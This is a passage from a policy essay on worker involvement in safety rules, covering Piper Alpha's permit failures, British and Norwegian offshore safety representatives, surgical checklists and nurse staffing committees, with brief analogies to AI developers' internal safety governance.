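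The government later adopted suitability rules for people with access to the most dangerous agents. It's unclear whether consulting scientists had made those rules better or merely less demanding, and the documents cited here contain no inspection findings that would help answer this. Inspectors could check whether laboratories completed the assessments and whether the second person was in the room, but they would find it much harder to tell whether researchers were reporting colleagues who worried them.

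## Offshore oil: safety representatives after Piper Alpha

Unlike the weapons scientists, who could usually break a secrecy rule without getting hurt, offshore workers who skip a safety rule may be among those killed as a result. The 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea showed that self-interest is not enough to secure compliance, so consulting workers about safety may still help. Since 1989, British offshore workers have been able to elect safety representatives, who have legal rights to inspect the platform and give their views. Norway's representatives can also halt dangerous work.

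### The permits on Piper Alpha

A permit to work is a signed form that authorises a particular job and sets out the precautions. Among other things, it should stop one team from starting a machine that another team has taken apart.

On 6 July 1988, a spare pump on Piper Alpha had no pressure safety valve because a crew had removed the valve for checking and covered the opening with a metal disc. One permit covered repairs to the pump and another covered the valve. Neither permit mentioned the other, and staff had probably filed one in the control room and the other in the safety office, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history*. When the pump in use failed that evening, the control room staff knew only about the repair permit and had the spare pump put back into service.

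Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that fuel had probably escaped where the valve should have been. According to BTW Media's *Piper Alpha permit to work shift handover accountability*, 61 of the 226 people on board survived and two rescuers died, bringing the death toll to 167.

The permit system was badly designed because nothing on one form warned the reader about the other. Staff also often failed to follow it. According to AIChE, signatures and gas test results were commonly missing, and operations staff often did not look at the site before suspending a permit at the end of a shift. AIChE quotes a finding that "the procedure was knowingly and flagrantly disregarded." Flight Safety Australia's *Fire and fury* reports that Cullen told a 2013 conference the system was inadequate but that, "so far as it went, it had been habitually and frequently departed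 from".

Consultation could plausibly have helped with the design, because the people who handled the forms every day knew where they kept them. Whether it would have helped with the missing signatures is less clear. A crew may skip a step because it is pointless, because a supervisor wants the pump running, or because nothing has gone wrong so far. Crew members who felt safe enough to answer would give the first two reasons if asked, but people seldom notice the third in themselves.

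Government inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the explosion, but did not catch the problem. Cullen found a striking contrast between their findings and the evidence at his inquiry, according to the Oil & Gas Journal (1990). The best argument for involving the workforce is probably that the crew saw the permits on every shift, whereas the inspectors looked at samples of the platform's equipment and practices.

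Cullen's report of November 1990 made 106 recommendations. The main one was that each operator should prepare a safety case for its platform, which the regulator would keep under review (Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament). The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, reprints another in *Play your part!*. It asked the regulator and the companies to encourage workers' involvement in safety, and singled out first-line supervisors, a sensible choice because they decide each day whether to accept a form with a signature missing.

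### What British representatives may do

Britain already had offshore safety representatives by the time Cullen reported. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989* (1989) came into force 14 months after the disaster and 14 months before his report. Everyone who works on the installation may vote, including contractors but not the manager. The manager divides the workforce into constituencies of three to 40 people, and each elects one representative, normally for two years. A representative may:

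- inspect any part of the installation every three months after giving written notice, or more often if the manager and employer agree;
- investigate hazards, the causes of accidents and colleagues' complaints;
- see the safety documents that the law requires on board, apart from individual health records;
- speak for colleagues when government inspectors consult them;
- take paid time off for these tasks and for training.

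An installation with a representative must also have a safety committee, which meets at least once every three months. All the representatives belong to it and the manager chairs it. It makes recommendations, and the manager decides what to do about them.

The company must consult representatives about arrangements for cooperation on safety and, since a 1992 amendment, about preparing the safety case. But the regulations don't require the manager to answer a recommendation or explain a refusal, so a company could comply fully and still consult only for show. The safety committee's functions include recording its business and sending the record to the owner, who is to keep it onshore for at least six years. The committee isn't obliged to do this, but where it does, an investigator can find out what the representatives asked for and when. An AI developer could easily make such a record compulsory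 for an internal safety committee.

Companies may also withhold information if its release would seriously damage the business for reasons unrelated to safety. Some exception of this kind is hard to avoid, and Anthropic's agreement with METR has one for model designs.

The regulations are weakest when danger is close, because safety representatives cannot order an activity to stop while they report it. If two or more representatives think an activity carries an imminent risk of serious injury, they must raise it with the manager, who must send a written report to a government inspector. A representative may also write to the inspector directly, "by the fastest practicable means".

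On land, trade unions could appoint safety representatives, but offshore the government chose to have the whole workforce elect them. The minister, Moynihan, told the Commons that the committees should involve workers fully whether or not they belonged to a union, according to Hansard's *Offshore installations*. Electing representatives this way has the advantage of including contractors and people who don't want a union. The unions objected that a representative without union backing could not stand up to management. The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea* reports that employers replied that the unions were exploiting public concern about safety to gain power, and that Cullen chose not to comment on offshore industrial relations.

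### Protection from dismissal

The 1989 regulations did not stop an employer from ending a safety representative's employment, and a representative whose employment ended lost the post. Robert Hughes, an Aberdeen MP, told the Commons that people had joined safety committees and then suddenly lost their jobs. Moynihan had promised to take up specific cases.

Many companies could remove a worker without dismissing him. *Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety* (Whyte 1999), a doctoral thesis on the industry after Piper Alpha, reports that subcontractors employed 70% to 80% of offshore workers, often for short periods. A manager who disliked a worker could choose not to ask for him again. On some rigs, managers stamped the worker's card "NRB" in red ink, for "Not Required Back". Cullen's report quoted a union official's evidence of a "fear factor" among the workforce, and noted that this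 fear made workers on Shell's installations reluctant to stand as representatives.

Cullen recommended legal protection against victimisation for safety representatives. In February 1992 the employment secretary, Michael Howard, told the Commons that the government would provide it as soon as it found a suitable bill (Hansard, 1992). Until then, he said, workers could complain to HSE anonymously, so the safety side was already covered. He added that victimising a representative so badly that he couldn't do the job would breach the 1989 regulations. That was a fair legal point, but prosecuting the operator would not have given the representative his job back.

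Two other MPs doubted that anonymous complaints worked. Malcolm Bruce described the case of Colin Jewell, who had reported safety faults to HSE. HSE upheld his complaint, and he could no longer find work in the North Sea. Tam Dalyell said that HSE asked callers, "Where, when, and who?" and dropped the matter if they couldn't answer. Howard replied that HSE had wide powers to investigate and that such remarks might discourage people from complaining.

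Whyte's later interviews with HSE inspectors tend to support Dalyell. Most were adamant that they needed the caller's name to investigate, and one said that they discouraged people from remaining anonymous. Inspectors had a practical reason, since they couldn't go back to an unknown caller with questions. But the government had relied on anonymity to protect workers while they waited for a law.

Five weeks after the debate, Parliament passed the *Offshore Safety (Protection Against Victimisation) Act 1992*. The Act made it unlawful to dismiss or penalise employees for acting as safety representatives or committee members, treating such retaliation like punishment for union activity. Its text sets no minimum length of service, although Whyte writes that it applied only to people with at least two years' service. It did not protect an ordinary worker who took a complaint to a representative.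 It also covered only employees, although self-employed contractors could vote and stand in elections for safety representatives.

The Act lasted less than 18 months. Parliament repealed it on 30 August 1993, when wider protection took effect in general employment law. Walden writes in *Safety victimisation* that the wider protection was part of implementing a European directive, and that employment tribunals were proving broadly sympathetic to employees victimised over safety. The rules are now in the Employment Rights Act 1996. They protect employees who raise safety concerns, and those who leave a workplace or refuse to return because of serious and imminent danger, according to a leaflet by the prison officers' union POA.

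Critics still thought the protection inadequate. O'Neill's *In the firing line* (2005) states that British workers could refuse dangerous work but risked being fired for it, and that hundreds a year said they had lost their jobs for speaking out. This fits Walden's findings, since even a sympathetic tribunal hears the case after the worker has lost the job. A contract worker must also show why nobody called him back. The criticism that representatives had no protection from dismissal was right about the law until March 1992, but since then it has been a claim about how well the law works in practice.

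### What representatives and managers reported

HSE paid researchers at Aberdeen University to study how the 1989 regulations worked. Their 1993 report, which Whyte summarises, found that 47.7% of representatives had feared some sort of victimisation, 16.6% had avoided raising an issue because of that fear, and 55.8% believed that management victimised representatives.

The last figure matters most for safety because it is about what representatives did. About one in six had kept quiet at least once about something they thought worth raising. The figure may understate fear across the workforce, since the people most afraid of management probably did not stand for election. But more than five in six did not report holding anything back, and a belief that managers punish representatives does not show how often they do.

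The industry cited the same study as proof that the system had broadly succeeded in involving workers. Whyte objects that the researchers found widespread fear and then recommended little more than better guidance. HSE published revised guidance in 1998, but Whyte found few substantive changes in it.

Whyte wrote from an openly Marxist position and relied heavily on the library of OILC, an offshore workers' organisation. The admissions he obtained from managers are stronger evidence than his general conclusions, because the managers had no reason to make themselves look bad. One manager described a job that left a large hole in the drill floor. Someone on the platform telephoned HSE to complain that no rescue boat was standing by below. HSE had the platform's manager called out of a meeting, then agreed with the company that the job did not need a boat. The company told the workforce "in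 no uncertain terms" that it was displeased with the complaint.

The caller was wrong about the rule but may well have been honest, and the company's reaction showed everyone on board that a mistaken complaint would cause trouble. Because workers can't know in advance which complaints an inspector will uphold, the reaction would also discourage some correct ones.

Another platform manager told Whyte that inspectors had threatened to shut down work because of the condition of a generator. His head office told him to refuse. The inspectors gave up after two hours of negotiation, though the manager thought the company should have been closed down. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that the strength of a British representative's main remedy, a report to the inspector, depends on the inspector's willingness to confront the company.

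In a 1997 survey by the polling firm MORI for Shell, 58% of the employees who responded agreed that speaking up could damage job prospects. However, five contract workers told Whyte that their company had introduced procedures that made it harder to dismiss them on the spot. Many workers also thought that attitudes had improved after Piper Alpha, before they began to slip back.

Representatives did not always use their rights. In a separate Aberdeen study, published in 1995 as part of HSE's evaluation of safety cases, more than 90% of workers could identify a correct definition of a safety case. But 19% of safety representatives didn't know that operators had a legal duty to consult them about it, and few regularly did more than read the safety case. The researchers were puzzled that representatives were less aware of the duty than the workers they represented.

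Managers said they struggled to turn a complex document into information that workers could use. Woolfson and Beck, academic critics whom Whyte cites, thought managers contradicted themselves by wanting the benefits of involvement while usually refusing to let trade unions help the representatives. Both explanations are plausible. A right to comment on a long technical argument is little use to someone untrained in reading one, and staff at an AI developer who receive a draft risk report may be in a similar position.

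### Whether companies consulted as the law required

HSE later inspected 41 offshore installations to see whether they were following the 1989 regulations. TUC's *Many offshore firms still fail consult workers* gives the results, from Britain's federation of trade unions:

| Result | Installations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only partial compliance, followed by a formal letter | 18 | 44% |
| Satisfactory, but inspectors gave verbal advice | 16 | 39% |
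| Satisfactory, with no advice | 7 | 17% |

The offshore union RMT said the oil companies were "fundamentally failing" to involve workers. Steve Walker, head of HSE's offshore safety division, told the trade magazine SHP that the results were "encouraging". He said that most inspections had confirmed general compliance and that the project had obtained improvements.

Walker was right that a majority passed, but 23 of the 41 is a narrow majority for regulations that had been in force for about two decades, and inspectors found something to correct at 34 installations. The figures also measure only whether companies met their duty to consult, not whether workers on the better platforms filled in their permits more carefully.

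After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster in the Gulf of Mexico, a panel led by Geoffrey Maitland of Imperial College London reviewed Britain's offshore rules. The panel considered HSE's results and concluded that the industry could get more out of safety representatives by training them beyond the legal minimum, according to SHP's *"Improve safety reps' training", experts tell offshore industry*.

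A duty to consult has been hard to enforce in other industries too. British construction managers must obtain workers' views on safety, but *Improving Consultation and Worker Engagement* reports that inspectors had issued only three improvement notices under that rule. It suggests that inspectors needed guidance on what good consultation looks like. Poor consultation is harder to spot than a missing guard rail, because a committee that meets every three months and changes nothing will still have its paperwork in order.

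### The Norwegian right to halt work

In Norway, a safety representative can stop work, pending a decision by the Labour Inspection Authority, if the representative believes that employees' life or health is in immediate danger and that nothing else can avert it. Section 6-3 of the Working Environment Act grants this power (Lovdata, *Act relating to the working environment, working hours and employment protection, etc*, 2005).

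The offshore rules describe how this works on a platform. The responsible safety delegate, as they call the representative, tells the person in charge of the operation to halt it. That person can propose another way to deal with the danger. If the delegate does not accept the alternative, the work must stop immediately, according to Havtil's *§ 35 Right of the responsible safety delegate to stop dangerous work*. (Havtil is Norway's offshore safety regulator.)

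When there is a disagreement about danger, Britain's 1989 regulations let the activity continue while the representatives' report goes to an inspector, whereas in Norway the activity stops while the authorities consider the matter. There is a good case for the Norwegian approach, because a mistaken decision to continue can kill people, while a mistaken halt loses the company some production. The requirement of immediate danger limits this loss by preventing delegates from using the right in other disputes, such as those over overtime.

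That requirement also limits what an AI developer could copy, because the right protects employees and a model in training rarely puts the engineers working on it in immediate danger. A company that wanted a similar right would need to define a different trigger, such as evidence that a model had got out of its test environment.

British workers have a similar-sounding power. Linklater, an industry spokesman, told Energy Voice that everyone offshore may use "stop work authority" if they believe a task is unsafe. This covers more people than the Norwegian right, and perhaps more kinds of danger. But a contractor who uses it relies on company policy and the general law against victimisation, and he may still worry that he won't be hired again.

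Norway's Working Environment Act also lets working environment committees make some decisions, whereas the British committee can only recommend. If a company has no committee, the government may give the committee's tasks, but not its decision-making authority, to the safety representative. The offshore regulations also provide for joint working environment committees. *Norwegian workforce involvement in safety offshore* (Hart, 2002) connects the Norwegian rules with a tradition of employee participation. That tradition may explain part of the rules' effect, and another country would not acquire it just by copying the wording of section 6-3.

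In its *Checklist for strengthening worker participation*, the Norwegian regulator Havtil writes that most employers say they depend on a committed and competent safety service, but that they can fall short on training, on giving representatives enough time and on involving them early enough. Late involvement is one of the signs of cosmetic consultation, and it evidently occurs even where representatives can stop dangerous work, so that power doesn't guarantee them a say in how the work is planned.

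None of the Norwegian sources cited here reports how often delegates halt work or what happens afterwards. A count alone would be hard to interpret, because few halts could mean that the platforms are safe, that managers fix dangers as soon as delegates mention them, or that delegates are afraid to halt work. A better record would include every demand for a halt, even those that ended in an alternative measure, and note how long each halt lasted, whether the authorities agreed with it, and whether the delegate still had the job a year later.

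### Do representatives reduce injuries?

The magazine Hazards, which campaigns for union representatives, cites research in which workplaces with a union presence had an injury rate 24% lower than those without one. It says there is no evidence that consulting workers alone, or having non-union representatives, has a similar effect. If that is right, Britain's offshore system may lack this benefit, because the whole workforce elects representatives and unions have no formal part in choosing them. But the lack of evidence may only mean that few people have looked for it.

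Any comparison of this kind has two serious problems.

Dangerous workplaces are more likely to have representatives. Hazards itself says that unions gravitate towards workplaces with many accidents. Suppose there are 20 factories of equal size. Without representatives, ten would have 40 injuries a year per 1,000 workers, and the other ten would have 10. Representatives cut injuries by a quarter wherever they exist, but eight of the dangerous factories have them and only two of the safer ones do. The factories with representatives will then average 25.5 injuries per 1,000 workers, and the others 16. A researcher who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that representatives made work about 60% more dangerous.

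Workers with a representative may also report more of their injuries. Suppose a platform has 100 injuries a year and workers report 60 of them. After they elect representatives, injuries fall to 80, but workers are less afraid and report 90% of them. The official figure rises by 20%, from 60 to 72, although injuries have fallen by 20%. This is plausible in an industry where 58% of one company's respondents thought that speaking up could hurt their prospects.

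Both problems make representatives look less effective than they are, but other errors can make them look more effective, so the true benefit is not necessarily larger than the figures suggest. For example, a well-run company may welcome representatives and also spend more on equipment, in which case the representatives would get credit for improvements due to the equipment.

Researchers can reduce the selection problem by studying a law that requires representatives whether or not a workplace wants them, and comparing affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones before and after the law takes effect. They could do this in Norway, where the rules on which undertakings must have a safety representative changed on 1 January 2024, according to *Safety Representative* by Arbeidstilsynet, the country's labour inspectorate.

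Researchers can deal with the reporting problem by counting deaths, which companies can hardly hide, but deaths are rare. In an industry with five deaths a year, a 24% reduction would lower the average to 3.8. Even if every death were a separate accident, researchers would need more than 20 years of records before the change, and as many after it, to distinguish that reduction from chance at the usual 5% level. Disasters make this harder, since Piper Alpha alone killed as many people as such an industry would lose in 33 years.

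A further difficulty is that a formally appointed representative may have very little effect. *The role and effectiveness of safety representatives* (Walters, Nichols and colleagues, 2005) reviewed the existing research for HSE and added detailed case studies. According to HSE's summary, effective representation depends on conditions such as support from trade unions outside the workplace, and most of the case studies lacked these conditions. A statistical study that counts every committee equally will therefore probably find a small average effect, even if the few effective ones prevent a lot of injuries.

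To study only whether people obey a control, permits would be more useful than injuries. An auditor could randomly sample permits from platforms with active committees and from similar platforms with inactive ones, then check the signatures, the gas tests and whether anyone visited the site before suspending the job. Crews complete thousands of permits for every serious accident, so the results would come much faster. The auditor would have to arrive unannounced, because crews could otherwise add missing signatures the night before.

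## Hospitals: surgical checklists and nurse staffing committees

An auditor has to watch an offshore crew to know whether it inspects a site before signing the permit. Hospital researchers have watched staff in operating theatres and compared what they did with what the form recorded. Hospitals have also introduced similar rules in very different ways, some under pressure from above and some through the staff who had to follow them, so it is possible to ask whether the method made a difference.

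### A checklist by order and by invitation

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, such as confirming the patient's identity. The team goes through them aloud during three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre.

*A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (2009) compares patient outcomes at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they adopted the checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients before adoption to 0.8% among 3,955 afterwards, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

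The study reported a remarkable benefit from a few minutes' conversation, but it had no comparison hospitals. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) suggests that staff may have worked more carefully because they knew that researchers were watching. Urbach and his colleagues instead studied ordinary hospitals in Ontario, where the government had pushed every hospital to use a checklist.

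Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to publish how often they used surgical checklists, starting in July 2010. A hospital that ignored the checklist would have had to disclose that publicly, though the ministry did not order surgeons to use it. More than a third of the 101 hospitals in the study began using the checklist in a single month, April 2010.

South Carolina invited every hospital in the state that performed surgery to join a 12-part surgical checklist programme. Each hospital that joined formed a team of clinical and executive leaders, according to Berry, Edmondson and colleagues in *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists to facilitate teamwork and behavior change*. As part of the programme, hospitals could adapt the checklist to their own needs, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *SC hospitals see 22% drop in post-surgical deaths*. Alex Haynes, a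 surgeon at Massachusetts General Hospital, led the study of the results, *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017).

| | Ontario | South Carolina |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason for using the checklist | Province required public reporting | Hospitals volunteered |
| Hospitals compared | 101, each before and after | 14 that completed the programme, 44 others |
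| Patients | All surgery, 61% of it without a hospital stay | Inpatients only |
| Periods compared | Three months each, about six months apart | 2010 and 2013 |
| Deaths | 0.71%, then 0.65% | 3.38%, then 2.84% (completed); 3.50%, then 3.71% (others) |

Ontario's small fall could easily be due to chance. In South Carolina, the hospitals that completed the programme ended up 22% better than the others after statistical adjustment, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain.

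The two results are closer than they look, so they don't firmly show that the checklist saved lives where hospitals volunteered and became paperwork where it was mandatory. Although Ontario's study covered more than 215,000 operations, its margin of error runs from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise. A 20% fall would be nearly as large as South Carolina's. Urbach and colleagues also began measuring only three months after each hospital introduced the checklist, while South Carolina's hospitals had up to three years to get used to theirs.

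South Carolina's hospitals also selected themselves. The study compares hospitals that completed the programme with all the others, including those that joined and gave up. A hospital that can complete all 12 steps probably has money, spare staff time and executives who care about surgery, and might have reduced deaths without any checklist. That explanation is less likely because the two groups had similar death rates and trends before the programme began, but those earlier figures wouldn't reflect later changes, such as a good new chief of surgery arriving in 2011. More than a quarter of the gap also comes from a statistically insignificant rise in deaths at the other hospitals.

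Urbach and colleagues tried to test whether enthusiasm mattered by comparing hospitals that adopted the checklist early, which they assumed were keener on it, with those that adopted it late. The early adopters did no better. This is only weak evidence against the idea that willingness explains the difference, because a hospital may have adopted the checklist early just to be ready for the public reporting.

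Ninety-seven of the 101 Ontario hospitals ran a special programme or training to introduce the checklist, although the province did not require teams to train together. The best way to compare an order to use the checklist with a programme that involves staff would be to assign hospitals to one or the other at random. Randomised trials have since found that checklists themselves can help patients, according to PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, but studies of hospitals introducing them have not consistently found the same benefit.

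### Complete forms and incomplete checks

Ontario's hospitals reported that they used the checklist in 92% of operations between April and June 2010, and in at least 98% from then on. A coordinator, often a theatre nurse, usually decided whether a team had completed it. Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health, who wrote an editorial accompanying the study, doubted the self-reported figures (The Hospitalist, *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*).

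At five British hospitals, audits showed staff using the checklist in 95% of operations, but researchers who watched 294 operations there saw staff take an active part in only 73% and heard them share all the information in 55%. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, which cites these figures, reports similarly inconsistent use in Colorado. It also cites a study in which records showed 100% completion of the checks before the first cut, although teams had altered or skipped most of the individual items.

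Poor use of the checklist could explain much of Ontario's disappointing result. Suppose a checklist lowers deaths by 22% when a team goes through all of it and has no effect otherwise. If teams complete it in 55% of operations, deaths will fall by about 12% overall. A study of Ontario's size would have only about an even chance of detecting a fall of that size.

After a Dutch hospital made the checklist mandatory, teams fully completed it in just 39% of operations, and the odds of death fell only for patients in those operations. This result fits the explanation above, but Urbach and colleagues think selection explains much of the pattern. Teams may skip the checklist in emergencies such as a haemorrhage, when the patient is already more likely to die.

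Part of the problem is who leads the checklist. In interviews for *Using i-PARIHS to assess implementation of the Surgical Safety Checklist*, a nurse in New Zealand worried that a nursing student who sees a mistake will not speak up when a surgeon rushes through the pause before the first cut. At one hospital in the same country, the anaesthetist leads the first pause, the surgeon the second and the nurse the third. This division costs nothing, and an anaesthetist there said it had improved "ownership".

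Staff may also need to know why a control matters. *Effective surgical safety checklist implementation* (2011) draws on interviews with surgeons and project leaders at five hospitals in Washington State. Success at these hospitals depended on whether leaders could explain persuasively why the checklist mattered and show people how to use it. Leaders can do both without asking anyone's opinion, so the study supports good explanation more than consultation. However, showing staff how to use a checklist in their own operating theatre tends to reveal the items that don't fit.

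In *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist*, Aveling, McCulloch and Dixon-Woods (2013) spent 112 hours observing operating theatres in two British hospitals and one African hospital. Many staff saw value in the checklist, but the researchers found some resentment of it in all three hospitals.

### Matching Michigan

The fullest account of how clinicians respond to a safety rule comes from intensive care. A central line is a tube that a doctor inserts into a large vein, and bacteria that enter with it can cause dangerous blood infections. To prevent these infections, the Keystone project in Michigan promoted five simple practices, including hand-washing and sterile drapes, along with measures to change how doctors and nurses worked together. The project reported a large fall in infections across more than 100 intensive care units.

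England's National Patient Safety Agency, a government body, tried to repeat this success in more than 200 units between 2009 and 2011 through a programme called Matching Michigan. Infections fell by 60%. But units still waiting to join improved just as fast as those already taking part, so the programme may have added little to an improvement that was already under way.

Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, wanted to know why. They spent about 910 hours in 19 units, 17 of which were in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Staff in one unit said the programme had transformed their care. Staff in five said it had boosted work already under way, and staff in the other 11 gave it little or no credit.

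On many wards the programme amounted to data collection. Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that they were supposed to use the checklist while a doctor inserted the line, instead of filling it in later as a record, and only two units consistently used it that way. One senior nurse said hospital executives e-mailed to ask why the unit hadn't submitted its figures, after which staff went back to "just tick boxing" and lost interest in how anyone inserted a line. A junior doctor admitted to inserting lines wearing only gloves for protection, because one of the consultants (senior doctors) did it that way and wouldn't allow any other method.

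Another consultant said the programme had been "dumped on top of us from above". The doctor wanted a consultation first, and thought the same measures would have felt different if they had come through a professional body such as the Intensive Care Society.

Asking first might also have improved the programme. Some doctors objected to wearing hats and masks because they thought the evidence for them was poor, and this small requirement reduced goodwill towards the rest of the programme. Others said they had already dealt with these infections and would rather work on pneumonia in patients on ventilators. The organisers could fairly reply that many units had never measured their infection rate. Some found theirs was far worse than they had thought.

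The figures shocked staff in the unit that changed most, and a young consultant there formed a group of doctors and nurses to act on them. He had a senior nurse watch each insertion and interrupt if the doctor made a mistake. The consultants accepted the same scrutiny, so junior doctors could see that the rule applied to everyone. (The US Energy Department had a similar reason to stop exempting presidential appointees from its polygraph tests.) Staff told the researchers that this was the first such programme that belonged to the unit.

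In the units that credited the programme, Dixon-Woods and colleagues found leaders who listened enough for staff to feel heard but also knew when to push. Some made good use of the programme's official status, which let them tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was now compulsory, much as Twitter's security staff could point to the FTC's order. A nurse who was already planning improvements called the programme "merely a hook" for them. Outside pressure and local ownership can evidently work together, at least when someone on the ward wants the rule.

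Hand-washing was consistently good in all the units, including the two outside the programme, and staff in all of them knew the recommended practices and widely used them. This casts doubt on the view that staff must feel they own a rule before they will follow it. English hospitals had by then been through years of mandatory reporting and national targets, which may well explain much of the compliance even though many staff considered them harsh. The three groups of units also differ in how far staff credited Matching Michigan, which isn't the same as how well they followed the rules, and some units that gave it no credit complied very well.

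The researchers did not audit compliance, and each visit showed them only what was happening at the time. One of them, Julian Bion, had been the programme's senior clinical lead, but the paper's account of the programme does not seem flattering.

### Fixed ratios and staffing committees

A rule on how many nurses a ward must have costs a hospital far more than a surgical checklist, which adds a few minutes to an operation. Managers and nurses also have opposite interests in how strict the staffing rule is.

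Since 2004, California law has required hospitals to meet minimum nurse-to-patient ratios, currently one nurse to five patients on general medical and surgical wards and one to two in critical care, according to *Citation Network Analysis of Nurse Staffing Research from the Past Two Decades*. Twelve other states then passed weaker laws that required hospitals either to have a committee responsible for staffing plans or to disclose their staffing levels in some form, according to *Nurse staffing and patient outcomes*.

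The committees' effect is hard to judge from national figures. Between 2004 and 2011, registered nurse hours per patient per day rose by 22.9% on general wards across the United States, so a state that set up committees and saw hours rise by a fifth would have done no better than the country as a whole. Hospitals also had other reasons to hire nurses, such as the federal government's decision in 2008 to stop paying for certain conditions acquired in hospital.

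The recent history of Washington and Oregon helps explain why a committee might change little. In Washington, staffing committees could only advise until 2023, because a hospital's chief executive could veto a staffing plan that the committee had passed, according to a nursing assistant quoted by the union SEIU Healthcare 1199NW (2023).

Washington's new law removed the veto and divided the committee's seats equally between front-line staff and administrators, so neither side can outvote the other. Its sponsor, Senator Robinson, said in Washington Senate Democrats' *Bill to help address health care staffing shortage signed into law* (2023) that real penalties would ensure hospitals followed staffing standards. Washington State Legislature's *Senate Bill 5236* (2023), as introduced, would also have set statewide minimum staffing ratios, but according to Robinson, the final law leaves the standards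 to each hospital's committee.

Oregon's HB 2697 added fixed nurse staffing ratios but kept the state's hospital staffing committees. Hospitals had worked with these committees of nurses and managers since 2002, and some would have preferred to continue without ratios. *The disastrous impact of HB 2697*, by the hospital group Asante, argues that the collaborative model had worked for two decades, backed by regular state inspections. Hospitals had to comply with the ratios from June 2024, and the state could fine them for violations from June 2025, according to the regulator, the Oregon Health Authority (2023).

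The new law also abolished the routine inspections held every three years and made enforcement depend on complaints. Figures in the Oregon Health Authority's *OHA Nurse Staffing Advisory Board Legislative Report* (2025) show 1,231 complaints in June and July 2024, and 3,002 in the same months of 2025, just after the fines began. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that staffing got worse, because nurses have more reason to complain when a complaint can lead to a fine, and several nurses may complain about the same shift.

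### Deadlock at RiverBend

The staffing committee at PeaceHealth Sacred Heart Medical Center at RiverBend, in Oregon, couldn't agree, and by June 2026 staff had filed 438 complaints against the hospital. The state had found violations in 93% of them. After combining overlapping complaints, it cited 278 violations and proposed fines of $497,250, according to Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *RiverBend's fines top $500,000 for breaking Oregon's nurse staffing law* (2026). The hospital had paid $16,000 and was contesting most of the rest.

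Some of the violations concerned missing staffing plans. More than 80% of the hospital's units had a plan by 2025, but talks had stalled on five units. Matt Calzia, a nurse who co-chairs the committee for the union, says the hospital's chief executive told members in October that he would rather pay the fines than let nurses use them as leverage. Calzia is a party to the dispute, and the executive has since left. PeaceHealth says it is committed to complying, that its staffing ratios are among the best in the nation and that it needs more guidance on a new law.

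Whoever is right about that meeting, the fines average about $1,800 per violation, which is small enough to make such a choice possible. If leaving a shift one nurse short saved a hospital $800, for example, the hospital would save money on average whenever the chance of a fine was below about 44%. That chance depends on how likely a tired nurse is to file a complaint after the shift.

Under a 2025 amendment by the Oregon Legislature, a hospital must follow a unit's staffing plan if there is one, and the legal ratio if there isn't. If the committee deadlocks and adopts no plan, the legal ratio applies, so a manager who is content with that ratio can get it by never agreeing to anything stricter. Nurses on the committee still vote, but they can only advise on the question they care about most, which is whether a unit needs more than the minimum.

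Rob Nosse, who chairs the Oregon House's health committee and used to work for the nurses' union, told Lookout Eugene-Springfield that about ten hospitals, mostly large ones, had failed to agree on staffing plans. He is considering legislation for 2027. A neutral arbitrator, like those who settle disputes between German employers and works councils, would give both sides a reason to compromise because neither could be sure of winning.

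For the same reason, a staffing committee without a binding minimum may change little. If the committee deadlocks, managers choose the staffing level, whereas a legal ratio would guarantee nurses at least the minimum. The main political question then becomes where to set that minimum, and hospitals took it to the legislature. Oregon's ratio for general wards was due to tighten from five patients per nurse to four on 1 July 2026, according to a blog post by the staffing company Medely. A bill that would have kept it at five was still in committee when the session ended in March, according to FastDemocracy (2026).

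But a legal minimum can't replace the staffing committee. *Nursing workload, nurse staffing methodologies and tools*, a research review, points out that hospitals with a legal minimum still have to identify patients who need more care than it provides, and staff the ward accordingly. RiverBend's newborn unit has about 30 babies a day, some of whom weigh a pound or two. Their nurses know which ones are close to going home and which can't be left alone, information that a statute can't include.

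Nurses also know how a hospital gets around the staffing rule. Alyssa Foshee, a nurse at RiverBend, normally looks after new mothers but often has to fill gaps in the newborn unit. She says that when nurses leave to deal with an emergency there, their own patients may have almost nobody watching them. A count of nurses in the newborn unit would not show this shortage. OpenAI and Anthropic face a similar problem when they move engineers to security, since somebody has to record the work those engineers left undone.

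Washington may soon provide better evidence. Its hospitals must record each time a nurse has more patients than the staffing plan allows, according to the Washington State Hospital Association. A hospital that follows its plan for less than 80% of assignments in a month must report itself within seven days, and may face an investigation and penalties. All hospitals must report their compliance rate every six months, beginning in January 2026.

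A hospital can meet the 80% threshold even if one of its units is short-staffed on every shift. If it has ten units of equal size and the other nine always follow the plan, it will report 90%. Hospitals also report their own figures, as Ontario's did. But the state publishes them online, according to the Washington State Department of Health's *Summary of revised law*, and it can investigate nurses' complaints left unresolved by the committee after 60 days. A researcher could compare the staffing figures with the complaint records, starting with hospitals that report near-perfect staffing while their nurses keep complaining.

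## Millstone and Boeing: insiders responsible for compliance

Some workers must check or report on safety as part of their job, unlike a nurse who reports a short-staffed shift on top of her ordinary work. Boeing pays some of its employees to decide, on the government's behalf, whether its aircraft meet federal rules. Nuclear plant workers have a similar duty in practice, because regulators rely on them to report anything unsafe, even if the report keeps a reactor shut. Both groups can cost their employer a lot of money by doing this well.

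Within 18 months of a federal order, workers at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut became more willing to tell managers about problems. In 2024, about five years after the second of two fatal Boeing crashes, experts still found employees at the company who feared retaliation.

### Complaints at Millstone before 1996

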